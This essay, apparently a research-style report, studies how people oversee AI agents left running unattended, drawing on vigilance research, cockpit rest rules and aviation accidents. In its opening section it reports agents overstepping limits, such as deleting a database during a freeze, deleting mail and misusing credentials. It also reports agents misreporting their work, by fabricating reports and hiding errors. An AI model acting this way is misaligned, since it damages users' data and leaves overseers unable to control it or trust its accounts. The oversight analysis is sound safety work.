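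The remaining error is leaving an agent running without a way to stop it remotely. Yue noticed the problem in time to save some of her mail, but from her phone she could only send the agent messages, which didn't stop it. A remote stop should end the program or cut off its access whether or not the agent follows instructions. An overseer can test one in a minute by starting a harmless job, walking away and trying to stop it from a phone.

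Enforced limits would have helped most in all three cases, because they don't depend on anyone noticing in time. A remote stop would not have helped Lemkin, who found out after the deletion, or OpenAI, which found out 54 days later.

### What the agent reports to a returning overseer

An overseer who returns after a failure will often ask the agent what happened, because that is the fastest way to recover context, but the agent's account may be false. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin accused Replit's agent of fabricating reports and user data to cover up the deletion. If he had believed the agent's false claim that recovery was impossible and given up, the claim could have done more lasting damage than the deletion.

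An agent's confession isn't much more reliable. The agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a catastrophic failure of judgement. But he had asked whether it had deleted the entire database "without permission during a code and action freeze", which already contained most of the answer. Language models tend to accept a question's framing, and "panicked" may only be what a person would write in an apology. An investigator can't learn from the confession which command the agent ran or why it still had access.

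OpenClaw's agent also apologised, telling Yue that she was right to be upset and promising that "It won't happen again", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The apology was consistent with what she had seen, but a promise made in a conversation is as easy to lose as her original instruction, so it should not count as an entry condition for the next run.

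The public does not know what the agent reported at the end of the Medicare run. When Martin wrote in late September, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. OpenAI has acknowledged hidden errors in other cases. In September it published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* lists hiding errors and misusing credentials among the behaviours reported. An overseer who relies on an agent's reports to know when to return may never be recalled if the agent hides an error.

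People can also give a wrong first account of an incident. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, it said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. OpenAI had documented the breach almost a month before it sent the email, whereas a developer called back in the middle of the night has minutes to work out what the agent did.

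A returning overseer needs records that the agent can't rewrite, such as the database's own history or the mail server's log of deletions. The overseer can use the agent's summary to decide where to look, but shouldn't rely on it to determine what was lost or whether it can be recovered. Even with good records, the overseer may face a hard choice. Replit's rollback, for example, restores the whole project to an earlier point and discards everything done since, so before using it, an overseer has to know when the damage began and what useful work came after.

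## Radar watches and baggage screening: what breaks do for a watcher

Nobody stepped in early enough in those incidents, but constant watching might not have been enough, because people tend to miss more the longer they watch. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. In the Second World War, Royal Air Force radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips that meant a German submarine, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study the problem in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

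### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a plain white surface on which a 6-inch pointer moved in a circle, one step a second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one movement in 100. Millisecond's computer version, the *Macworth Clock Vigilance Test*, has 12 in half an hour, or about one in 150.

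The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when some participants watched for two hours without a break, their accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then more slowly until the end. Others watched for half an hour, rested for half an hour and watched again, and the break fully restored their performance.

Mackworth also tested two changes that involved no rest. One group listened for a telephone while watching the clock. They did worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when a message after an hour urged them to try harder. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft, and Mackworth told them to expect more signals while it crossed a danger zone. This made no difference. An overseer may therefore need more than a notice that the next phase is risky, although the participants knew that no real aircraft was in danger.

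The rest condition shows how well a watcher performs after a break, but there were no skips to miss during the break itself. Suppose a watcher catches 85% of skips in the first half-hour after starting or resting and 75% after that (invented figures), with 12 skips every half-hour. One person watching for two hours catches about 37 of 48. Two people taking turns catch about 41. One person who alternates half-hours of watching with half-hours away, with no replacement, catches about 20. In this example, rest adds about four catches, but leaving the pointer unwatched during breaks loses about 20.

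Later researchers found the decline in many other tasks, though its size varies. The National Academies report that at least half of the eventual loss usually comes within 15 minutes. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. For signals that stayed in one place, he found that the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. He also harshly criticized the research because most experimenters had given people little practice and had not established how well they could detect the signal before the watch began.

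### Depleted resources or wandering attention

Psychologists explain the vigilance decrement in two main ways. According to resource theory, watching is hard work that uses up particular mental resources, such as those needed to keep a standard in mind and compare each event with it. Under-load theories instead say that watching is too monotonous to hold anyone's attention, so the mind wanders.

The two explanations for why a watcher's attention fades lead to different expectations about breaks. If watching depletes a resource, complete rest should work best, and switching tasks should help less the more the new task resembles the old one. If monotony is the problem, a change of task might work as well as rest, and a very short interruption could be enough. Alejandro Lleras, a psychologist quoted by the University of Illinois News Bureau, holds a view of the second kind, proposing that people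 stay focused by briefly dropping a goal and taking it up again.

In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) compared rest, other tasks and continued watching. Students saw a small oval flash on a screen every 1.2 seconds and pressed a key when it appeared 25 millimetres from the centre instead of 20. In the larger of two experiments, 521 students did this for three and a half minutes, spent a little under two minutes in one of five ways, and then resumed the task. Sensitivity here measures how well they told the two distances apart, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance.

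| Activity during the interruption | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rest, with a countdown | 0.860 | 0.913 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | 4 ms slower |
| Watching for a rare letter | 0.867 | 0.871 | 25 ms slower |
| Remembering the positions of dots | 0.863 | 0.853 | 18 ms slower |
| Watching the ovals without a break | 0.874 | 0.831 | 41 ms slower |

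The gain from rest was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Only the changes in sensitivity after rest and after continued watching were statistically significant. The order of the five groups also fits resource theory, since remembering letters has the least in common with judging distances. In the first experiment, with 266 students, sensitivity fell by about 0.025 both for those who switched to watching for letters and for those who carried on with the ovals. An overseer who switches from watching one agent to watching another may therefore get little rest.

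Those sessions lasted only a few minutes, so they provide little direct evidence about a night shift. The countdown may matter more for AI oversight. Helton and Russell argue that a break of unknown length can become another vigilance task, because people keep waiting for the original task to resume. An overseer waiting for an alarm has no countdown, and may come back less rested than the time away would suggest.

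Some older results suggest that people can recover without complete rest. Gruber (1963), in *Sensory Alternation and Performance in a Vigilance Task*, had eight high-school students detect brief interruptions in a line on a screen or in a tone. Switching between watching and listening every half-hour helped them stay alert over two hours. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe another experiment where a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in vigilance. Either theory fits these findings, since listening is a change of scene and also rests the eyes. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all the evidence.

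Watchers may also see as well as before but become less willing to report what they see. Signal detection theory distinguishes *sensitivity*, the ability to tell a signal from everything else, from the *criterion*, how much evidence a person wants before reporting a signal. A stricter criterion reduces both false alarms and correct detections, and both often fall during a watch.

Researchers disagree about how much sensitivity falls too. Klein and Feltmate review an analysis of 138 experimental conditions that found an average loss of 0.71, measured against the random variation within each experiment. But watchers often make so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall further, and then a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and included some animals without four legs as lures. They found that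 people became more cautious during the task but no worse at telling targets from lures. The measure that Helton and Russell used can also shift with the criterion, so some of the benefit they found may have been a greater willingness to respond.

### The 20-minute limit at airports

European Union rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous work on X-ray images of passengers' bags. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) describes the limit as a precaution without clear evidence behind it, and tests it with an hour of simulated cabin baggage screening. One group of screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked for the full 60 minutes. Performance did not decline in either group. The breaks reduced distress but did not improve performance. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018) describes a study of the same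 design, carried out with Oslo Airport when it introduced remote screening. Screeners judged each bag "OK" or "NOT OK".

That choice may partly explain why they held up better than Mackworth's participants. A screener has to examine and judge every bag, while someone watching the clock does nothing until a skip occurs. Teichner noted that performance tends to decline less with complex displays than with simple ones. Dangerous items were also fairly common in the simulation, appearing in one bag in eight in one condition.

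The result covers a single hour. In a longer laboratory study, Ghylin and colleagues (2007) had professional screeners work through four one-hour blocks. After the first hour, the screeners found fewer targets but also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests a stricter criterion for reporting a target. A 20-minute limit may still be worth having for the screeners' comfort, but these studies give little reason to think it helps them catch more weapons.

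Someone who approves an agent's actions one by one is in much the same position as a baggage screener, but the testers in Anthropic's August study caught fewer dangerous commands the longer they worked. One difference is that each tester saw only one dangerous command, sometimes after more than 50 harmless ones.

### When targets are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by asking participants to search images for tools among other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

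*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements* shows how rarity and time can combine.

Participants in the study monitored moving objects in blocks of just under two minutes. With 16 targets in a block, they missed 29% at first and about 17% later, so practice helped. With only two targets in a block, misses rose from 40% to as much as 76%. Two targets are too few to give a reliable figure for any one block, but the trends clearly ran in opposite directions.

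When Buser and colleagues varied the share of bags containing a target, the screeners' criterion for reporting a target shifted, while breaks had no effect on performance. A break does not make targets more common, so a watcher who has learned to expect almost none will return with the same expectation.

### An AI that fails once in a thousand actions

Suppose an overseer reviews every action of an agent that fails on one action in a thousand. Participants in Yan's experiment took about 12 seconds to review each request. At that speed, the overseer would see a failure about once every 3 hours and 20 minutes, and roughly 90% of 20-minute sessions would contain none.

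Signal detection theory gives an idea of what such an overseer would miss. Imagine that each action gives the overseer a feeling of suspicion, which we can score on a scale. Harmless actions score 0 on average and failures score *d′*, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The larger *d′* is, the easier it is to tell them apart. An overseer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should object when the score exceeds

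*x* = *d′*/2 + ln(*β*)/*d′*, where *β* = (1 − *p*)/*p* × *F*/*M*

Here *p* is the share of actions that are failures, *F* is the penalty for a false alarm and *M* is the penalty for a missed failure. As failures become rarer, *β* grows and the overseer should demand more evidence before flagging an action. The table covers 10,000 actions, 10 of them failures, with *d′* set to 3, which makes failures fairly easy to distinguish from other actions.

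| Cost of a missed failure | Failures missed, of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 7.9 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 times a false alarm | 2.3 | about 117 |
| 1,000 times a false alarm | 0.7 | about 670 |

The overseer is equally perceptive in every row, but in the first they miss most failures because objecting is rarely worth the trouble. Real people probably don't adjust this far. With the same *d′*, and with misses and false alarms treated as equally bad, the formula predicts 7% misses when half the items are targets, which matches what Wolfe and colleagues found. When one item in a hundred is a target, it predicts 51%, well above the 30% they found.

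Rest can still help if fatigue has reduced *d′*. Klein and Feltmate cite a 1970s review that put the loss at about 20% in the experiments where sensitivity fell significantly. In the middle row, a 20% loss would raise the number of missed failures from 2.3 to about 4 in ten. A break that fully restored sensitivity would let the overseer catch one or two more failures in ten, whereas an overseer who became as cautious as the one in the top row would miss five or six more.

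One remedy is to make failures seem less rare. Gruber lists two established ways to prevent a decline, among others: giving watchers feedback on their performance and adding artificial signals that they must treat as real. The National Academies report that people who train with frequent signals do better later, even when signals become rare. A company could insert harmless fake failures into an agent's work and tell the overseer afterwards which ones they missed.

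Another option is to show the overseer fewer actions. Suppose a classifier picks out 100 of the 10,000 actions, including 9 of the 10 failures. Failures then make up 9% of what the overseer sees. Even if they treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, by the formula they would catch about 7 failures instead of 2. This is a reason to call an overseer back for selected actions rather than have them watch everything. But the overseer never sees the tenth failure, and the harmless actions that a classifier selects will often look suspicious to a person too, which makes the remaining judgements harder.

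### What the next action depends on

A screener can judge a bag from its image alone, so a screener who returns after ten minutes doesn't need to know what was in the bags that went through in the meantime. Mackworth's participants could likewise report a skip without knowing what the pointer had done before the break.

An agent's action often makes sense only in light of earlier ones. Deleting a folder may be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether the agent successfully copied it an hour ago. An overseer has to remember earlier actions while watching, which can make watching harder. Helton and Russell report that in their earlier experiments, performance declined faster when people also had to hold letters or positions in mind. *Is semantic vigilance impaired by narrative memory* (2018) gives the resource-theory explanation that two tasks sharing a limited resource can use it up faster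 than it recovers.

A break might therefore help an agent's overseer more than it helps a screener, but it also leaves the overseer with more to catch up on. While the overseer rests, the agent may make the copy or fail to make it, and the overseer will have to find out which before judging the deletion.

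## Rest in the cockpit and the loss of Air France 447

Airline pilots also have to catch up after a rest, and aviation has detailed rules for resting in the cockpit. Under *controlled rest*, one of two pilots may nap in the seat during a quiet part of the cruise while the other flies. It is meant for unexpected tiredness, and airlines should not rely on it when they plan duties. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia permit it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not allow it on airline flights, although an FAA working group set up in 1991 drafted guidance for it. Some US pilots nap anyway. *Controlled Rest on the Flight Deck* (2018), by the Fatigue Countermeasures Working Group, cites a survey of US regional crews in which 56% of respondents had been on a flight where one pilot arranged to nap.

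### Rules for a nap in the seat

The captain judges whether the phase is quiet enough for one pilot to sleep. The aircraft must have finished climbing and have a working autopilot, and the captain considers the weather, fuel, distance to other aircraft and any faulty equipment. The pilots also discuss how alert they both feel, since one of them will be flying alone. They agree on a waking time and go over the route and the duties the awake pilot will take on. The sleeper fastens the harness and moves the seat back, clear of the controls.

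European guidance limits the rest to 45 minutes. The UK CAA's *GM1 NCC.GEN.106(d) Pilot-in-command responsibilities and authority*, which sets the same limit for non-commercial flights, explains that this keeps actual sleep to about 30 minutes and so limits deep sleep. The rest is followed by a 20-minute recovery period, during which the pilot may not take control of the aircraft. The two pilots then hold a briefing. Air Canada's recovery period was only 15 minutes in 2011, and the Honourable Company of Air Pilots, a London guild, expects 10 to 15 minutes to be enough but prefers 15. The whole process should end at least 30 minutes before the descent.

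The awake pilot must end the rest early if equipment fails, an emergency develops or the autopilot has to be disconnected, and keeps control until both pilots agree that the one who was resting is fit to resume. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) point out in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study of longer rests with one pilot flying, that the awake pilot alone decides whether to end the rest early. They also note that the European guidance calls for a briefing after the rest but doesn't specify what it should cover.

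The rules therefore cover waking up more precisely than context recovery. At one airline, crews lost radio contact several times because they had switched the sound to headphones so a colleague could sleep and had not reset the speakers properly. The Fatigue Countermeasures Working Group recommends that pilots check every switch before the rested pilot resumes duty.

The pilot who is meant to stay awake may also fall asleep, so many airlines have the pilots tell the cabin crew about the rest. The awake pilot then calls the crew about every 20 minutes at night or every 30 by day. Only someone who is awake can make that call, whereas the nightly report that Yuvanelis relied on arrived whether or not his agents had started. Of 18 airline procedures that the group reviewed, 11 required pilots to tell the cabin crew and 3 more required it only in two-pilot operations. But one operator said that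 its crews mostly failed to follow the procedure properly because it was so demanding.

### The NASA nap study

Much of the case for controlled rest comes from *Crew Factors in Flight Operations IX* (Rosekind, Graeber and colleagues, 1994), a study of 21 volunteer pilots flying Boeing 747s across the Pacific. The researchers randomly assigned 12 pilots to a rest group, who took turns resting for 40 minutes during the cruise. The other 9 kept working during a matching 40-minute period. The study covered four consecutive flights in the middle of a 12-day trip.

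Pilots in the rest group slept during 93% of their rest opportunities. They took about 6 minutes to fall asleep and slept for 26 minutes on average. Four of the nine pilots in the other group also fell asleep, despite instructions to keep working, and two of their naps lasted more than 10 minutes.

The pilots took a 10-minute reaction test before each flight and three times during it. The researchers counted any response slower than half a second as a lapse. They also recorded brain waves and eye movements over roughly the last 90 minutes of each flight and counted signs of sleepiness lasting more than 5 seconds.

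| Measure | Rest group (12 pilots) | No-rest group (9 pilots) |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses during flight | 81 | 124 |
| Pilots with 10 or more lapses during flight | 3 | 5 |
| Signs of sleepiness late in the flight | 34 | 120 |
| Pilots with at least one such sign | 50% | 78% |

The no-rest group's reactions were already 14% slower than the rest group's in the test before the nap. They were 10% slower just after the rest period and 16% slower shortly before the descent, so the nap can't explain most of the later gap.

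The lapse totals are also weaker evidence than they appear. Two pilots in the no-rest group had 78 of its 124 lapses. The other seven averaged 6.6 each, almost the same as the rest group's average of 6.8, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The nap may have protected a few pilots who would otherwise have done very badly, without making the others much more alert. The recordings of brain waves and eye movements are better evidence, because the groups differed significantly on those measures.

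None of this shows that a flight is as safe while a pilot naps. Like Mackworth's experiments with breaks, the study measured how rest affected the person who rested. During the naps, two other crew members stayed on duty, two NASA researchers were also in the cockpit, and one of them woke the sleeper on time. Most modern airliners have two pilots, so a nap leaves only one on duty, an arrangement Rosekind and colleagues did not test.

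### Impairment after waking

A nap can impair performance before improving it. The Fatigue Countermeasures Working Group reviews research on people who napped in the afternoon after sleeping too little. They were more alert within 5 minutes of a 10-minute nap, but showed no significant improvement until half an hour after a 30-minute nap. Naps at night gave poorer results. A 10-minute nap at 4 a.m. only kept performance from falling further, and one at 7 a.m. made it worse immediately after waking.

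Sleep inertia is worst on waking and eases quickly over the first 10 to 15 minutes. It usually passes within 20 to 30 minutes but can last longer, and Rutten and colleagues advise planning for up to 35 minutes. It tends to be worse after a longer nap, after waking from deep sleep, in someone already short of sleep, and at the hours of night when the body clock most favours sleep. These conditions often occur together, because tired people fall into deep sleep sooner. In the NASA study, deep sleep made up about 12% of sleep on night flights and 4% on day flights. Short naps reduce sleep inertia but don't prevent it entirely, since it can follow a nap without any deep sleep.

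The Canadian Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Report A11F0012* shows how severe the impairment can be. In January 2011, an Air Canada first officer slept for about 75 minutes on a night flight to Zurich because the captain wanted to give him a substantial rest. About a minute after he woke, the captain pointed out an aircraft coming towards them 1,000 feet below, which posed no danger. The first officer initially mistook Venus for the aircraft. When he saw the actual aircraft, he thought it was descending onto them and pushed the nose down. The captain pulled it back up, but the sudden movement injured 14 passengers and 2 flight attendants.

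The captain had not told the cabin crew about the rest, the pilots had not agreed to end it after 40 minutes, and the first officer had no time to recover. The TSB interviewed other Air Canada pilots, who knew the term sleep inertia but not how badly it could affect them. They thought the recovery period was for catching up on the flight. Some believed that a useful rest had to last 90 to 120 minutes, which would probably have left them groggier. In training, they had heard the procedure read out but had not been told the reasons for its limits.

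Better training would not fully solve the problem, because people are poor judges of their own alertness. In the NASA study, napping did not change how alert pilots said they felt, although the recordings showed that it made them less sleepy. Judging alertness is even harder for someone who has just woken, because their thinking is slow and confused. A fixed recovery period removes the need for that judgement.

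### Four and a half minutes over the Atlantic

On the night of 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It carried a captain and two co-pilots so that each could rest outside the cockpit while the other two flew. Two qualified pilots were at the controls the whole time, so this was not a case of controlled rest.

The times below come from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover.

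| Time (UTC) | Event | Time from disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| about 2:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit | 8 min before |
| about 2:08 | The co-pilots turn slightly left, probably to avoid weather on the radar | 2 min before |
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and the co-pilot on the right takes control and raises the nose | 0 |
| 2:10:16 | The co-pilot on the left says they have lost the speed readings | 11 s |
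| about 2:10:36 | The speed display on the left becomes correct again | 31 s |
| 2:10:50 | The co-pilot on the left starts calling the captain | 45 s |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously | 46 s |
| about 2:11:42 | The captain returns | 1 min 37 s |
| about 2:11:45 | The stall warning stops | 1 min 40 s |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea | 4 min 23 s |

The aircraft had climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and begun to fall. When the captain returned to the cockpit, it was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up, and it crashed, killing everyone on board.

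### The captain's view on his return

The BEA considers it certain that the captain heard the stall warning and noticed the vibration and the raised nose on his way to the cockpit. Together with the rapid descent, these cues pointed to a stall.

Other information was no longer available when the captain returned. He had missed the climb and the loss of speed, and he couldn't detect either from the altimeter, because the aircraft was falling back through roughly the altitude at which he had left it. The speed readings became invalid again within seconds of his return. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything, but they didn't understand the events well enough to describe them, and there was no time for the questions he would have needed to ask.

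The stall warning was misleading. It relied on sensors that measure the angle at which the wings meet the air, and the system treated their readings as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning went silent while the stall was at its worst. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which silenced it. To someone who had just walked in, the alarm seemed to come and go without reason.

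The captain never identified the stall. The BEA believes that it was probably too late to recover the aircraft when he returned, and that only a very determined crew with a good grasp of the situation might have done so.

### The timing of the rest and the handover

The captain left as the flight was entering the intertropical convergence zone, a belt of storms near the equator. Waiting until the aircraft had crossed it would have delayed his rest by only about 15 minutes. The BEA questions the timing but finds it understandable, because the crossing looked normal, most other captains at the airline rested at the same point, and one of the co-pilots knew the aircraft and the route better than he did. Thousands of flights cross the zone each year without an accident, so an entry condition based on common practice can go untested for years.

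The handover was better than its reputation. The captain listened while one co-pilot told the other about the turbulence, the cloud they were in, the temperature that kept them from climbing and the failed attempt to log on with air traffic control in Dakar. The BEA found nothing missing from the briefing that would have changed what followed.

The captain was less clear about command. He had implied that the co-pilot on the right, who was flying, would stand in for him, but he never said so in front of both men. That co-pilot had 807 hours on this type of aircraft and his colleague had 4,479. After the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced man took the lead without anyone formally giving him command. The captain had also left no instructions for crossing the storms and had not responded to the flying co-pilot's wish to climb above the cloud. The BEA thinks this added to the co-pilot's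 anxiety, and suggests his later nose-up inputs might partly have been an attempt to make that climb.

### Absence and error

The two pilots at the controls and their equipment directly caused the crash. The co-pilot flying the aircraft raised the nose sharply and kept doing so. Neither pilot began the procedure for unreliable speed readings or mentioned the stall warning. The aircraft displayed a stream of failure messages, but none indicated that the speed readings were wrong.

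With the captain away, the cockpit had one fewer experienced observer and it was unclear who was in charge. Calling him back sooner would probably not have made up for that. He arrived 52 seconds after the first call. If the co-pilot had called him the instant the autopilot disconnected, the same delay would have brought him back at 2:10:57, six seconds after the continuous stall warning began. A firm nose-down input could still have brought the aircraft back under control then, but he would have had only seconds to see why it was needed.

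The captain might have helped more if he had been in the cockpit from the start. He might have noticed the climb and ordered the co-pilot to stop it, and his rank would have given the order more force. The co-pilot on the left did notice and told his colleague several times to descend, but he didn't say what altitude or nose angle to aim for, and his colleague's correction was too small.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the captain would have prevented the accident. The same co-pilot had been flying since take-off and would probably have continued. The captain would have replaced the co-pilot in the left seat, who had more than twice his hours on this type of aircraft. All three men had practised handling unreliable speed readings in a simulator that season, but the exercise lacked the many messages they met on the night. The BEA also studied earlier incidents in which aircraft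 lost their speed readings in cruise. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, and none carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed. The captain's failure to recognise the stall on his return is weak evidence either way, since he had missed everything that led up to it.

Those earlier crews stayed safe because they kept the aircraft reasonably steady. No airliner in flight has a fully safe holding state, but the A330 briefly had something close to one. Even after the failure, its controls tended to hold level flight if the pilot didn't move the nose up or down, and the speed display on the left was wrong for only 29 seconds. The crew needed to keep the wings level and otherwise do very little, but the sudden disconnection startled them into action.

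### Oversight of an agent at night

Controlled rest leaves one qualified pilot awake, and Air France 447 had two awake, but a developer who goes to sleep may leave nobody watching the agent. Even a perfect safety record for controlled rest would therefore be weak evidence that an agent can safely be left alone overnight. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that data from today's long-haul flights cannot predict how pilots would cope if one flew alone while the other slept.

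A developer woken at 3 a.m. after several hours of sleep is likely to have worse sleep inertia than a pilot after a half-hour nap, so the developer should have at least the 20 minutes that pilots get to recover. If the agent has paused safely, the developer can take that time. Until the recovery period ends, the developer should be able to keep the agent stopped but not to approve a deletion or restore a backup, because either action could do as much harm as the Air Canada first officer did when he pushed the nose down.

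An alarm on an agent can also fail the way the stall warning did. For example, if a monitor counts errors in a log and the failure stops the logging, the alarm will stop while the damage grows. A recall alarm should stay on until a person clears it. It should also show when it started and what the agent has done since, a record the captain of Air France 447 lacked for the 97 seconds before he returned to the cockpit.

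The timing of the captain's rest suggests checking what an agent will do next, as well as what it is doing now, before leaving it alone. If it is about to change a live database, the overseer can wait until that step is finished before leaving.

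## A European test of one pilot flying while the other sleeps

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a much longer absence than a 45-minute nap. In *extended minimum crew operations* (eMCO), one pilot flies alone for up to about 150 minutes during the cruise while the other sleeps. The airline would plan this absence before take-off. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into whether eMCO could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. The research included two simulator studies, one in which the resting pilots stayed awake and one in which they slept.

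### The proposal

In February 2023, AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reported that Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault Aviation were pressing for eMCO. Airlines put three or four pilots on some long flights so the pilots can take turns resting, and eMCO would let two pilots operate some of those flights. Supporters also hoped it would ease a pilot shortage and let the resting pilot sleep in a proper rest area.

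Any saving depends on the rules for working hours. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit because they assumed that the limits on pilots' duty hours would stay the same. If regulators allowed a longer working day in return for the sleep, two pilots could cover flights that now need three. But a pilot who woke a colleague early might then leave the crew without enough permitted hours to reach the destination.

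Before one pilot leaves, the autopilot must be on, the aircraft must have no fault that would end the rest period, and the crew must expect no weather or airspace problems that would end it. The pilots then hold a *transition briefing* on the aircraft's condition, the route ahead, what the lone pilot should do if something goes wrong, and what state the flight should be in when the rest period ends. Two qualified people therefore judge the risk together at the start, but once one leaves, the other alone decides whether the phase is still low risk.

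The recall conditions, which the project calls abort criteria, include certain aircraft warnings and a workload too high for one person. The returning pilot waits for sleep inertia to pass, then gets a second briefing on what happened during the absence. All of this has to fit within the 150 minutes, which leaves a little over two hours for sleep.

### Two emergencies in an A350 simulator

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes a test of this arrangement with nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Each crew flew two scenarios. The captain always took the resting role, and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone. The captains did not sleep. A researcher took them to a briefing room or a coffee bar and brought them back one to four minutes after the lone pilot pressed the call button.

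In one scenario, it was clear when to recall the captain. About ten minutes after the captain left, a hydraulic system overheated, and the aircraft gave an amber caution with a single chime. The crew's checklist listed that signal as a reason to end the captain's rest. All nine lone pilots called the captain within about three minutes. One carried out the first steps on the warning screen before calling, because he thought they mattered more than waking the captain a few seconds earlier.

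In the other scenario, a passenger fell ill on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, and the cabin crew called the cockpit four times. Because of a simulator fault, one cockpit crew received the calls earlier than the table shows.

| Minutes into the scenario | Message from the cabin | Lone pilots who then called the captain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A passenger is dizzy but responsive | 2 |
| 20 | The passenger is unconscious but breathing | 2 |
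| 30 | The passenger is awake, and a doctor on board calls the condition stable | 0 |
| 35 | The doctor calls the condition critical and wants to land as quickly as possible | 5 |

The same nine pilots flew both scenarios, so differences in character can't explain why all nine recalled the resting pilot in one scenario but only some did in the other. The clarity of the signal probably explains much of the difference. However, the hydraulic failure also threatened the aircraft, which might have made the pilots call sooner even without a rule.

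The delay mattered because a captain had to wait 15 minutes after the call before acting or joining in decisions. The two captains whose colleagues called after the first message could have resumed work by minute 30, before the emergency. The five whose colleagues waited longer to call could not properly take part until minute 50 at the earliest, 15 minutes after the doctor asked to land.

Niedermeier and Buch also report that calling early tended to reduce the lone pilot's workload. The individual ratings support this only weakly. Early callers and late callers gave the same average rating, 3.9 out of 10, for the mental demand of their time alone. One early caller's rating of 8.5 makes the early callers' average much higher than it would otherwise be. His crew had chosen to land at a nearby airport, which left little time to prepare.

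### Reasons for waiting

The pilots who called early expected the work to increase and wanted the captain to follow events as they developed. Those who waited often mentioned their experience of medical emergencies. They thought first officers would call earliest, senior first officers later and captains last, and the other pilots agreed in the debriefings. The study was too small to test this.

Waiting seemed reasonable at minute 30, when the passenger was awake and stable. If the improvement had lasted, the pilots who called early would have interrupted the captain's rest for nothing. But calling too late is the more serious mistake, because it leaves a single pilot to handle an emergency and choose an airport, while an unnecessary call only loses the captain some sleep.

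The flight schedule also discouraged pilots from waking their resting colleague. After the first crew, the researchers asked participants to consider the operational consequences of ending the rest. One said that deciding whether to wake the captain "took quite a lot of mental capacity", and that this pressure was the main reason he had not done so immediately. Others said they would probably have waited longer on a real flight.

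Almost all the pilots also mentioned pressure from colleagues. People are reluctant to wake a tired person without good reason, and several first officers said it would be harder if that person was their captain. A simulator can't reproduce this pressure properly, especially when the captain is awake nearby. The participants also knew that something would interrupt the rest, so real delays could be longer than those in the study.

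The pilots asked for recall conditions that were as clear as possible, and the checklist could have been clearer if it had said to call the captain whenever a passenger lost consciousness. The call would then have come at minute 20, and the captain could have resumed work at minute 35, just as the emergency began. Such a rule would also wake captains for passengers who faint and recover within a minute, but the airline would have accepted these interruptions in advance, so no first officer would have to justify the call.

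### Diversions decided alone

In 8 of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain had returned and completed the recovery period. The crew later changed four of those choices.

In the clearest error, one lone pilot turned towards Lisbon after overlooking that its airport had closed. Lisbon was the most obvious choice for the sick passenger, but the weather there worsened during the scenario and severe crosswinds eventually closed the airport. The pilot discovered his mistake while briefing the captain, and they went to Faro instead. The error would have delayed the flight by only a few minutes, but discovering it during the approach could have created much more work.

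A second pilot gives a crew another chance to find a mistake, but the crew can still miss it. Two of the other changes, for example, are harder to call corrections. After losing two hydraulic systems, both crews chose London despite an alert to land as soon as possible, although it was about an hour further away. They had calculated the landing distance without reverse thrust, which still worked, so every closer runway seemed too short. Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether the crews left it out deliberately, and they question whether the longer flight was safer.

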